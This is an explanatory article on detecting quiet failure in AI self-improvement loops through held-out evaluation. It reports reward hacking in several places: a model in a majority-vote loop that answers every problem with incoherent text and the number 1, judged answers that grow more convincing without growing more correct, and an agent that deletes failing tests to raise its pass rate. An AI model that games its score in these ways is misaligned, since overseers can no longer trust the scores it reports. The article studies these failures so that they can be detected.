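# Detecting quiet failure in self-improvement loops with a held-out evaluation

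## Self-improvement loops and the scores they give themselves

A self-improvement loop is a repeated cycle in which an AI system produces outputs or proposes changes to itself, an automatic procedure scores them, and the next round builds on those that scored well. Developers use such loops to train large language models (neural networks that generate text) and to improve the software around them, mostly because marking everything by hand is too slow and expensive. A known weakness is that the same procedure both decides what to keep and measures the loop's progress, so the score can rise for many rounds while the system gets no better, or gets worse, at tasks outside the loop. A held-out evaluation guards against this by testing the system on tasks that are never used in training and scoring the results with something other than the loop's own procedure.

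*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for calling a process self-improvement. The process must run without people labelling or correcting as it goes, and it must be iterative, with each round using the results of the last. It can still include a separate teacher model, a test suite or a reward model (a network trained to predict how good an answer is), as long as the cycle is automatic once it starts. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) lists the things that can change from round to round as prompts, model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training data, training pipelines, and harnesses (the code that coordinates a model's tools and actions).

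### One round of a loop

As an illustration, suppose a developer wants a model to get better at mathematics problems. The model, acting as the *generator*, writes ten answers to each of 100 problems. Of these 1,000 answers, 400 are right and 600 are wrong. A *filter* then decides which answers the loop keeps. The filter can be a test, a majority vote among the answers, a reward model, or a language model that gives a verdict, called a *judge*. Here, it accepts 360 of the right answers and 180 of the wrong ones. The loop discards the rest, trains the model on the 540 it kept, and begins again with the updated model.

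Two-thirds of the kept answers are right, against 40% before filtering, so a model that learns to imitate them should improve. But nothing inside the loop can separate the 360 right answers from the 180 wrong ones. That requires *ground truth*, a correct answer or outcome established without the filter. The *blind-spot rate*, written β, is the share of the generator's wrong answers that the filter accepts, here 180 out of 600, or 30%. Nobody can calculate it from the filter's verdicts alone.

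### Three common forms

The simplest kind of loop fine-tunes a model on its own accepted answers, which means training it further on those examples. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did this with GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, using questions that had known answers but no worked reasoning. One question, from the CommonsenseQA test, asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the options are a mouth, a grocery cart, a supermarket, a fruit basket and a fruit market. The model wrote a short rationale and then picked an option. If it picked the grocery cart, which is the right answer, the loop kept the rationale. Otherwise the model tried again with the right answer as a hint, and the loop kept the new rationale, without the hint, if it led to that answer. Each round fine-tuned the original GPT-J on everything kept, rather than training the latest version further,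 to limit overfitting. The resulting model then wrote the next batch of rationales. On CommonsenseQA, the final model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model about thirty times its size.

STaR's filter was about as good as filters get because it compared each answer with an answer key, but it didn't check the reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues assumed that rationales ending in the right answer are better than those that don't. That seems fair on average, but on a question with five options, a blind guess passes one time in five, along with whatever reasoning came with it.

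Other loops use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with a high numerical reward become more likely, and let the model supply the reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without an answer key. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The most common final answer to each problem was treated as correct, and solutions that matched it earned a reward of 1, while the rest earned 0. The updated model then wrote the solutions for the next step. Early in training, this worked about as well as rewarding true answers, but with longer training the model could learn to agree with itself on wrong ones. This is a case of *reward hacking*, which means raising the score being optimized without getting better at the task it represents.

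Majority voting is one of several ways a model can score its own answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rewards for agreement among a model's answers from rewards for certainty, meaning how strongly the model's probabilities favour the words it produced. When answers have no short final form to vote on, a judge can score them instead. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 70B both wrote and graded responses for three rounds of training.

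An agent loop can leave the model's weights unchanged. In this kind of loop, a coding agent, which is a language model that edits files and runs programs, changes a piece of software and keeps the edits that improve a score. Andrej Karpathy's AutoResearch popularized the pattern. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the agent edits a script that trains a model, runs the script for perhaps five minutes, reads the validation metric (performance on data outside the training set), commits the edit or rolls it back, and repeats. *Rehearse* (2026), a study of such loops, counts them as self-improving because the agent improves code that it will run in the next round.

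Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, applied the recipe to their own product, a checker for people memorizing the Quran. The agent had to write a program that identifies which verses occur in a noisy speech transcript and splits the transcript by verse. It was given a starting program that always abstained, 258 labelled recordings and a scoring script it could not edit. The agent could try one idea per experiment. It saved its change, ran the scorer, kept the change if the score improved and otherwise restored the old version. It stopped after 30 experiments, an hour, or about 15 experiments without a gain. In one run, the agent kept 24 of 30 edits.

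Ground-truth labels supply the score in that loop. I think this moves the problem of a fallible filter rather than removing it.

The loop uses the same 258 recordings in every round to decide which edits to keep, so the score on those recordings is part of the selection process, however good the labels are.

### Why a filter stands in for ground truth

Yang and colleagues point out that getting ground truth from expert annotators is expensive and hard to scale. He and colleagues add that once a model matches or passes the experts in a specialized field, people may be unable to supply reliable answers. A stronger model could do the grading instead, but the developers of the strongest model have no stronger one to use.

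The other reason is the hope that checking an answer is easier than producing one, as it is with sudoku. The *generation-verification gap* is how much a model's outputs improve, measured against ground truth, after the filter removes the ones it rejects. Training on the remaining outputs can improve the generator if the gap is positive, but the filtering adds no useful training signal if the gap is zero or negative.

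*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes this as gap = J(filtered outputs) − J(all outputs), where J is average true quality. In the invented round above, the gap is 67 − 40, or about 27 percentage points, and the next model should improve by roughly that much if training reproduces the kept answers faithfully. Computing J requires ground truth, so a loop without it cannot measure the gap its progress depends on.

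A developer also cannot assume the gap will be positive. Song and colleagues had a range of models, all from 2024 or earlier, check their own answers to mathematics problems. For small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every checking method, even though they solved a fair number of the problems. When the checking model stayed the same, the gap shrank as the generator got stronger. When Song and colleagues ran the loop repeatedly, the gap fell to about zero within a handful of rounds.

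Still, self-supplied scores often work. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared training updates from majority votes with those from true answers in five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The average updates pointed in the same direction, to within measurement error, because mistakes on unrelated problems mostly cancelled out. Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to be a poor substitute where many problems share the same mistake. In their longer runs, training on true answers still finished ahead on held-out problems.

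### Internal scores, held-out scores and three sets of tasks

An *internal score* is any number computed through the loop's own filter. One example is the pass rate, which was 54% (540 out of 1,000) in the invented round. Another is *filtered quality*, the internal score of the outputs that passed, such as the average grade a judge gave to the answers it accepted. Filtered quality is not the share of kept answers that were right (67%), because measuring that share requires ground truth.

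A *held-out score* measures performance on a *held-out set* of tasks that never enter training, as marked by a grader outside the loop. Both the tasks and the grader need to be independent. Chen and colleagues point out that a fresh benchmark has independent tasks but perhaps not an independent grader if it is marked by the same family of judge that guided the search.

Tasks kept out of training can also still influence decisions. *MAGNET* (2026), which describes another automated research loop, uses one evaluation set to diagnose errors, choose between models and decide when to stop. It warns that the chosen model may come to specialize in that set, and recommends a separate test set for the final report. A fuller arrangement uses three sets. The agent studies its failures on the *development set* and proposes fixes. The *gate set* is used only for *promotion*, the decision to keep a change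 and make it the starting point of the next round. The *sealed set* influences no choices, including when to stop and which round's model to publish.

A gate set gives weaker evidence than a sealed set because changes are kept only if they do well on it. In EvoAudio, one of the systems Chen and colleagues reviewed, candidates that gained on the promotion set did not always gain on the outside benchmarks. The term "held out" can obscure the difference between gate and sealed sets because some authors use it for any tasks outside training. Chen and colleagues use it only for tasks that played no part in selection, and they found an evaluation of that kind in only 60% of the 90 self-described recursive self-improvement studies they coded.

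Even a dataset that comes already split needs some care. CommonsenseQA has 9,741 training questions, 1,221 development questions and 1,285 test questions with withheld answers. Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR until performance levelled off and reported the best results. That is common practice, but any questions used to pick the best round have influenced a choice, so they can no longer serve as a held-out set.

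### What makes the failure quiet

A loop that has stopped improving anything can go on running perfectly well. Nothing crashes. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, keeps falling, because a wrong answer that got past the filter is as easy to imitate as a right one. The pass rate rises, promotions accumulate, and every chart drawn from the filter looks healthy. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a 2026 study of a model trained against a judge,

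 the judge's pass rate on 1,319 school mathematics problems went from 0.716 to 0.938 while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. Anyone reading only the judge's figures in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) would have put the model at 94% correct. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics loop whose accepted skill changes kept passing their tests for 123 rounds, during which the robot never once succeeded at the target task.

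This can happen even when the filter has no systematic flaw. Chen and colleagues calculate the expected results for a loop that tries 99 proposals, none better than the starting system, and keeps any that beats the current best development score. Each score is the true value plus independent random noise. On average, the loop promotes about four proposals. If the noise is normally distributed, the reported score ends about 2.5 standard deviations of that noise above where it began, while the expected gain on tasks not used in the selection is zero.

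A training crash is a different kind of trouble, since the run halts or the loss shoots up and somebody notices. In ordinary overfitting a model memorizes its training examples and does well on those but badly on new ones, whereas in a quiet failure the answers to the training problems may themselves be wrong, with the filter marking them right. Model collapse is the loss of variety that sets in when a model trains on unfiltered copies of its own text, and developers add filters partly to prevent it. (Shafayat and colleagues, and He and colleagues, also use "model collapse" for a late fall in accuracy under self-supplied rewards, which is much closer to quiet failure.)

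## How a loop's own score can rise while performance does not

Five mechanisms can lift an internal score while held-out performance stands still or falls. Some of them need a flawed filter and some don't, and one loop can suffer from several at once. The arithmetic behind most of them is short, so somebody with a loop's logs can estimate how much of a reported rise each could account for. (A plain bug in the scorer can imitate any of them.)

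### Stricter selection

The average score of the outputs a filter keeps depends on how good the generator's outputs are and on what fraction the filter rejects. Suppose the scores of all outputs follow a normal distribution. If the filter keeps the top half, the kept outputs average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean of all outputs. If it keeps only the top tenth, they average 1.75. (Each figure is the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff divided by the fraction kept, 0.399/0.5 and 0.1755/0.1.) If a judge's scores have a mean of 6 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.5, tightening the filter from the top half to the top tenth raises the reported quality from 7.2 to 8.6 without any change to the generator.

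A loop's own score can rise without any improvement in performance even if nobody changes a threshold. If a loop always keeps its best 100 outputs but goes from generating 200 per round to generating 1,000, it goes from keeping the top half to keeping the top tenth. Likewise, keeping the best of 16 answers to each problem rather than the best of 4 raises the average kept score from 1.03 to 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

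The kept outputs may well be better than the discarded ones. If the filter's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and both are normally distributed, the top tenth by score is about 0.88 standard deviations above average in true quality, and training on it could help the next model. If the correlation is zero, the top tenth is no better than the rest. In either case, the average score across all outputs, kept and discarded, would have stayed at 6, so the rise from 7.2 to 8.6 does not measure the generator's performance.

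### A growing blind spot

A pass rate counts every output, so a stricter filter lowers it. But a pass rate can mislead in another way. Write a for the generator's true accuracy, s for the share of its right outputs that the filter accepts, and β for the blind-spot rate. Then

pass rate = a·s + (1 − a)·β

where the first term counts right outputs that pass and the second counts wrong ones. In the invented round with 1,000 answers, this gives 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, as before.

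Now take a model with 60% accuracy and a filter that accepts 95% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones. Here are two ways for its pass rate to climb from 65% to 85%:

| | Accuracy (a) | Right outputs accepted (s) | Wrong outputs accepted (β) | Pass rate | Right among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 95% | 20% | 65% | 88% |
| The blind spot grows | 60% | 95% | 70% | 85% | 67% |
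| The model improves | 87% | 95% | 20% | 85% | 97% |

The pass rate depends on three unknowns, and different combinations of them can produce the same rate. The loop's logs would therefore look the same for the last two rows, even though a third of the new training data is wrong in one of them.

β can rise even when nobody changes the filter, because it also depends on which errors the generator makes. Suppose a filter accepts 5% of careless slips and 95% of plausible-looking mistakes. If one error in six is plausible-looking, β is 0.20. If 72% are, β is 0.70. Filtering shifts the mix toward plausible-looking mistakes, which make up 79% of the wrong answers accepted in the first round. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes selection in a related loop as removing the errors a verifier can detect and retaining the ones it can't.

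A model can often improve by training on data like what this loop kept in its first round, 88% of which was right. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), a loop trained on school mathematics kept only solutions that had the right answer and passed a set of checks on the reasoning. The share of right-answer solutions that passed every check rose from round to round, and accuracy on MATH-500, a separate set of harder problems, rose from 45.5% to 51.2% over five rounds. With a filter that checked only the final answer, MATH-500 accuracy peaked at 47.2% in round two and then slipped to 46.2%. A rising pass rate is therefore not by itself a sign of failure. The problem arises when training easily changes what a model's mistakes look like but hardly changes how many it makes.

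*More Convincing, Not More Correct* documents a loop of that kind. At the start, accuracy was 20.9%, and the judge accepted 96.4% of the right answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones. The identity gives the reported pass rate: 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716. After training, the judge accepted about 91% of the wrong answers. By the same arithmetic, the share of accepted answers that were right fell from about 28% to about 21%, so by then the judge did hardly better than picking answers at random.

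The model in that loop judged its own answers, so the judge might have become more lenient during training. To rule this out, the study froze the original judge and gave it wrong answers from before and after training, on a subset of 128 problems. It accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones. Because the judge was fixed, the increase came from changes in the answers. The later mistakes that passed were shorter on average and no more ornate, with a clean layout and wrong arithmetic.

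Subtracting a from both sides of the identity gives the amount by which the pass rate overstates accuracy:

pass rate − a = (1 − a)·β − a·(1 − s)

The gap can never exceed 1 − a, because β cannot exceed 1. A model that is right 90% of the time can appear at most 10 points better than it is, while a model that is right 20% of the time can appear 80 points better. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports measurements that fit this pattern. When the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, the gap reached 0.735 out of a possible 0.791. When the same model could reason step by step, on a related set of problems, its accuracy started at 0.836 and the gap was 0.086 out of a possible 0.164. The gap can therefore be largest on tasks the model mostly fails, which are often the ones its developer most wants it to improve on.

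Accuracy can also fall while the pass rate rises. If a drops from 60% to 50% and β goes from 0.20 to 0.90, the pass rate in the example climbs to 92.5%. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models answered questions about medical images and revised their answers over five turns of feedback from a verifier. Average accuracy fell from 41.20% to 38.58%. The study connects this decline to wrong answers that the verifier accepted and thereby locked in, but some right answers must also have turned wrong, because accepting a wrong answer leaves accuracy unchanged.

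### Selection on noise

In the null loop of Chen and colleagues, described earlier, luck alone gets about four of 99 equally good proposals promoted. The derivation takes only a few lines.

The loop promotes any proposal that scores higher than the current system. We assume the random errors in the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution.

Under this rule, the current system is always the one with the highest score so far. The loop therefore promotes proposal number i only if its score is the highest of i + 1 scores: its own, those of the i − 1 proposals before it, and that of the starting system. Since only luck separates them, each of the i + 1 is equally likely to come top, and the chance of promotion is 1/(i + 1). The first proposal has a chance of 1/2, the second 1/3, and the ninety-ninth 1/100. Adding these up gives the expected number of promotions:

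1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

About half of the 4.2 fall within the first ten proposals, and the rest are scattered over the other 89. On a chart, this looks like quick early progress followed by diminishing returns, which most people expect from a working loop.

The final system's score is the highest of 100 draws. If the errors are normal, the highest draw averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, while the starting system's score is a single draw and averages the mean itself. The loop therefore reports an expected false gain of 2.51 standard deviations. If every candidate has an independent 50% chance of solving each of 200 development tasks, the standard deviation of a score is about 3.5 percentage points, and the loop reports an average rise from 50% to about 59%. An outside grader whose own errors average zero for every system would find an expected gain of zero.

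How far chance raises the best score depends on the number of candidates scored, not the number of rounds. A loop that tries 100 candidates in each of ten rounds makes 1,000 draws, and the highest of those is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

Comparing a real loop's promotion count with a null loop's gives a rough check on whether luck could explain it. *Veritas* (2026), which improves a system for writing verifiers of agents' work, ran 32 rounds with one proposed edit in each and kept four. A null loop with 32 proposals would keep 3.1 on average, and the count varies by about 1.6 from run to run, so keeping four edits is not evidence for or against improvement. Evidence for those edits has to come from tasks that weren't used to choose them. In one run, the Quran-transcript loop described earlier kept 24 of 30 edits, where a null loop would keep about three. Luck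 of this kind cannot explain that, although the edits could still work better on those 258 recordings than on new ones.

Real loops break the independence assumption in several ways, with different effects. Candidates usually face the same development tasks, so their scores share much of the same random error. The shared error cancels when the loop compares two scores. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.75, the expected number of promotions stays at 4.2, but the false gain halves to about 1.26 standard deviations. At a correlation of exactly 1, the loop promotes nothing. Requiring a proposal to win by some margin also reduces the number of promotions.

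On the other hand, an agent that reads its failures on the development tasks and writes fixes for them isn't drawing errors at random. Its proposals can improve scores on those tasks in particular, which would raise both the promotions and the false gain above the null figures. Chen and colleagues therefore offer the null loop as a reference point, not a bound.

There is some direct evidence of this effect in practice. Chen and colleagues cite Athanor, a system for automated research on training methods, whose developers re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Without selection, one would expect this for about half.

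### Pressure on a fixed proxy

In the null loop, all candidates are equal in quality. Usually candidates differ, and the filter's score is a proxy that tracks their true quality with some error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements of what happens as a model optimizes such a proxy harder.

Tracking true quality through a long optimization would have taken an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of responses. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the result with the gold model. They optimized using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling,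 where the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

As their measure of optimization they used the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of a model's outputs has moved from that of the starting model. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

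- R = d(α − γd) for best-of-n sampling
- R = d(α − γ log d) for reinforcement learning

where R is the gain over the starting model, and α and γ are constants fitted to each setting. (Gao and colleagues write β for the second constant, which here would clash with the blind-spot rate.)

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For example, if α = 1 and γ = 0.2 in best-of-n sampling, the gold gain is 0.80 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, returns to 0.80 at d = 4, and reaches zero at d = 5. The proxy score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d once d is large. At d = 4 the proxy gain would be roughly four times its value at d = 1, while the gold gain is the same at both points.

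The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/2γ and falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning gain peaks at log d = α/γ − 1 and falls to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. If a loop moved its generator the same distance every round and followed the reinforcement-learning curve, with its peak at round 6, its performance would return to its starting level at about round 16, and neither the peak nor the return would be visible in the proxy score.

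Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They had less confidence in the reinforcement-learning formula near the origin, where its slope is infinite, and they found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Why does the gold score fall, rather than just level off? Ordinary noise in the proxy doesn't explain it. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then

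expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy is real. With no variance in quality, none of it is, as in the null loop. This effect is called *regressional* Goodhart. It is one form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Under it, the true gain never falls as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true performance mainly to another form, *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimization moves the model outside the range where the proxy's training data applies. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and an optimizer will keep lengthening answers well past the point where it helps.

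The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same account. Early in training, a high proxy score goes along with real quality, but strong optimization leads to kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and superficial features dominate the scores of those outputs. If so, noise in the filter can produce a plateau in the held-out score, but a sustained decline larger than the noise in that score suggests that the generator has reached outputs on which the filter is wrong in a consistent direction.

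The 2022 paper also found that larger proxies, and proxies with more training data, gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, though below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not overoptimize more: the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for the 6-billion-parameter model as for the 1.2-billion one, but those were the only two sizes tested. A penalty for moving away from the starting model worked about as well as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their training settings.

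They also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions they did not test, retraining the proxy on fresh human labels k times along the way would add γ·d·log k to the final gold gain. A self-improvement loop, as defined here, has no people labelling as it runs, so it cannot get this benefit on its own.

These results date from 2022 and come from models in the GPT-3 series, with another reward model serving as the gold standard. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for models that can actively manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not. They also did not establish how far it is safe to optimize against a proxy trained on a given amount of data, because their constants showed no clear pattern as data size changed.

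Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up that question. Their answer is that the best achievable gain grows like

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The two terms are separate limits. A model that stays close to its starting point cannot gain much, however good the proxy. And M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the data can identify the best of those and is silent on all the rest. In their simplified theory, true rewards are normally distributed, and the best of many normal draws is only slightly better than the best of a few. It is the same slow growth that gave 2.51 standard deviations for 100 candidates and about 3.2 for 1,000.

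Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4, and doubling M from there adds less than 3%. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the budget K in step with log M, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization. In best-of-n sampling, where K is close to log n − 1, ten times as many comparisons therefore support a search over about ten times as many candidates.

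Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold gains depend on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the gains well, with R² between about 0.95 and 0.99 across ten settings, and clearly better than M or √M. The evidence for the square root over a plain log M is weaker, because the two fitted equally well for the smallest proxy and the difference was statistically significant only for the two larger ones.

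The revisit supplies the missing link to data, but the basic warning of 2022 still holds. Its evidence is limited because the experiments reweighted or selected from fixed pools of responses instead of training a model, and they used no human preferences. Aouad and colleagues also located each peak by looking at the gold scores, which a loop without ground truth doesn't have. Still, the result implies that if such a loop's filter never receives new information, M stays fixed while each round of training moves the generator further, and at some point K passes what the data can support.

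### A criterion that changes between rounds

Many loops change their filter, on purpose or as a side effect, though the discussion so far has assumed that it stays the same. When one model both writes and grades the answers, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, each round of training changes how it grades as well as how it writes. Of the 90 systems in the census by Chen and colleagues, 14 changed their own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those reported no fixed outside reference to govern the changes.

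When the judge changes between rounds, scores from different rounds are no longer on one scale. Suppose the first judge gives the first model's answers an average of 6.0, and three rounds later the current judge gives the current model's answers 7.2. If the developer has saved the old answers and has the new judge score them, they might get 7.0. In that case, 1.0 of the 1.2-point rise came from the change of judge, and at most 0.2 is a difference between the models by the new judge's scoring. More crudely, and without any judge, an agent whose software passes 80 out of 100 tests can delete ten of the failing tests, which raises its pass rate to 80 out of 90, or 89%.

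*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this *evaluator drift* from *selection distortion*, which a fixed but biased evaluator can cause. Each can also worsen the other. Gong and colleagues point out that revising an evaluator on outputs it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots. In the earlier example, a third of the accepted outputs were wrong at a blind-spot rate of 70%, so a judge retrained to treat accepted outputs as good examples would learn from those mistakes too. Wang and colleagues similarly describe how evaluators and models that adapt to each other tend to settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

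A fixed reference helps only if it applies to the scores being compared. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system discussed by Chen and colleagues, checks each replacement evaluator against fixed labels or objective results before adopting it. This makes the evaluators comparable with one another, but not the scores they give. The system's evolved prover, which writes mathematical proofs, appeared to beat a human-engineered one when the grading panel included the system's own grader. Without that grader, the two scored about the same, at 4.03 and 4.08.

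*VeriFine* (2026) trains models to reason about physical environments. Because the loop's main judge evolves, the developers measure performance with a separate anchor judge built from human annotations. Over recent updates, the loop tracks how much performance has changed and how far the change in the main judge's reward differs from that. When performance has levelled off but the main judge's reward is still climbing, the loop collects cases for revising the main judge, including both low-scoring and high-scoring outputs.

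A change of criterion leaves the generator alone at first, so the held-out score doesn't move. It may move later, in either direction, once the generator has trained on what the new criterion selects. Held-out curves therefore differ from one mechanism to the next, even though the internal score goes up in every case:

| Mechanism | Internal score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter selection | Filtered quality steps up with each tightening, while the pass rate falls | Flat while the generator is unchanged |
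| Growing blind spot | Pass rate climbs, then flattens below its ceiling | Flat, or falling if right answers turn wrong |
| Selection on noise | Best score rises in steps, often early and then rarely | Flat on average |
| Pressure on a fixed proxy | Keeps rising with distance from the starting model | Peaked, and eventually below the start if optimization continues |
| Changing criterion | Jumps or drifts upward as the criterion changes | Flat at first, then peaked or falling if the generator follows a worse criterion |

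## Runs in which both scores were recorded

Most loops record only their internal scores, so nobody can tell afterwards which of these held-out curves the model followed. In a few published runs, researchers withheld the ground truth from the loop and recorded the model's score against it alongside the internal score. Most of these runs involve mathematics, where a program can easily compare a final answer with a known one. Some of the models stopped improving, and others ended up worse than they began.

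### A late collapse under majority voting

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems in separate runs, rewarding solutions that matched the most common of 32 answers. For each set, they also did a second run that rewarded correct answers instead. Their held-out score was average accuracy on the AMC, an American school mathematics contest, and on the 2024 and 2025 exams of the harder AIME, with 32 attempts at each problem.

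The most difficult training set was DAPO, a collection of 17,398 problems, mostly from a competition mathematics website. At first, held-out accuracy rose about as fast as in the twin run. It peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, at roughly twice the starting level and about three-quarters of what the twin eventually reached. Then it collapsed, while the twin kept improving. The average self-reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped at about the same time. By step 1,200, the model was answering every problem with incoherent text followed by the number 1.

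A model can get the maximum reward by answering 1 to every problem. Suppose that 20 of the 32 solutions to a problem end in 42 and the other 12 end in various other numbers. The average reward is 20/32, or 0.625. It rises to 1 if the other 12 solutions also end in 42, whether or not 42 is right. A model that always solves the problem correctly gets an average reward of 1, but so does a model that gives the same number for every problem. The fixed answer also gets full reward on problems the model cannot solve, and Shafayat and colleagues suspect that this is why the collapse comes sooner on harder training sets.

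On the other two sets, majority voting roughly matched training on true answers for a time. On MATH-12K, which has 12,000 competition problems of more varied difficulty, accuracy collapsed only when training went beyond two passes through the data. On a set of 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, accuracy held up for ten passes. But at 16 problems per step, ten passes take only about 575 steps, roughly the point at which the DAPO run peaked, so the AIME run may have ended before accuracy could collapse. A single pass through DAPO takes nearly 1,100 steps, so the model in that run passed its peak before it had seen every problem once.

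A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH-12K, with mixed results on the AIME problems. Both models belong to the Qwen family, so it is unclear how well the timing carries over to other model families.

Self-reward could be high without collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, the self-reward quickly climbed close to 1 and settled at about 0.9, yet held-out accuracy stayed high through three passes. They also ran the loop on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, without the answers. The model eventually settled on one answer per problem for nearly all of them, and its accuracy remained high.

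Their explanation starts from the training method, which compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the others. Once all 32 solutions to a problem agree, the difference is zero and the model learns nothing more from that problem. A model trained on 30 problems soon reaches agreement on all of them, but one trained on thousands keeps encountering problems where its solutions disagree, so training begins to favor a rule that produces agreement on every problem at once. This is a conjecture, but it fits the logs, where the KL divergence stayed far lower on the easy third than on the full set.

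### A judge that accepts more while accuracy stands still

The self-judging model in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* stalled but never collapsed. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems and judged them. The loop then paired an accepted answer with a rejected one to the same problem and applied direct preference optimization, which makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Chenyu Zhou, who ran the study, checked the final answers against a key withheld from both the judge and the training process.

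The rise in the judge's pass rate from 72% to 94%, described earlier, took only two rounds. Three runs with different random seeds gave almost the same result. When Zhou extended the loop to five rounds, the pass rate stayed at about 90%. Accuracy on a sample of 128 problems rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points, less than the variation between runs.

Zhou then replaced the judge with the answer key and kept the rest of the training the same. The gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval and not from this kind of training in general. But accuracy rose by only about three points even with perfect feedback. The flat accuracy in the main experiment was therefore partly due to a training recipe that could improve the model only slightly.

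A more serious weakness is that the low accuracy was artificial. Zhou kept the model from reasoning before it answered, and the gap was much smaller without that restriction.

A programming experiment partly addresses this objection. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning freely, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and the same model acted as judge. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 points higher than the true success rate, measured by unit tests the judge could not see. When the judge chose among all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. No training took place, so the judge's selection was enough to widen the gap.

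Results also varied between runs. Zhou repeated the full loop five times with a different model, Gemma-3-12B. The judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of the runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two. A developer who had run the loop only once and got one of those two results would have concluded that the judge was safe. That risk is widespread, since only 22% of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' census evaluated two or more reruns of the full loop.

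The surface signs also differed. Gemma's outputs grew longer in the three inflated runs, whereas the Qwen model's accepted mistakes had become shorter. An alarm for only one of these changes would have missed the other.

### A steady 3% error rate

An internal score can also stay level while performance gets worse. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, by Dushyant Rajput, Nirdesh Chauhan and Siddharth Kosaraju, reports an example in systems called cascades. To save money, a cascade gives every question first to a cheap model, the student. A second model, the verifier, accepts or rejects each of the student's answers, and a stronger model, the teacher, replaces the rejected ones. In the self-improving version, the student trains on the teacher's replacements, so the verifier's rejections determine which questions the student trains on.

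To find out what the verifier missed, Rajput and colleagues used a setup they call a wind tunnel. They chose mathematics problems with known answers but showed the verifier only the problem and the student's worked solution. A separate program compared the student's final answer with the known one, purely for measurement. This let the researchers count the verifier's mistakes while it worked under the same conditions as on a task with no answer key.

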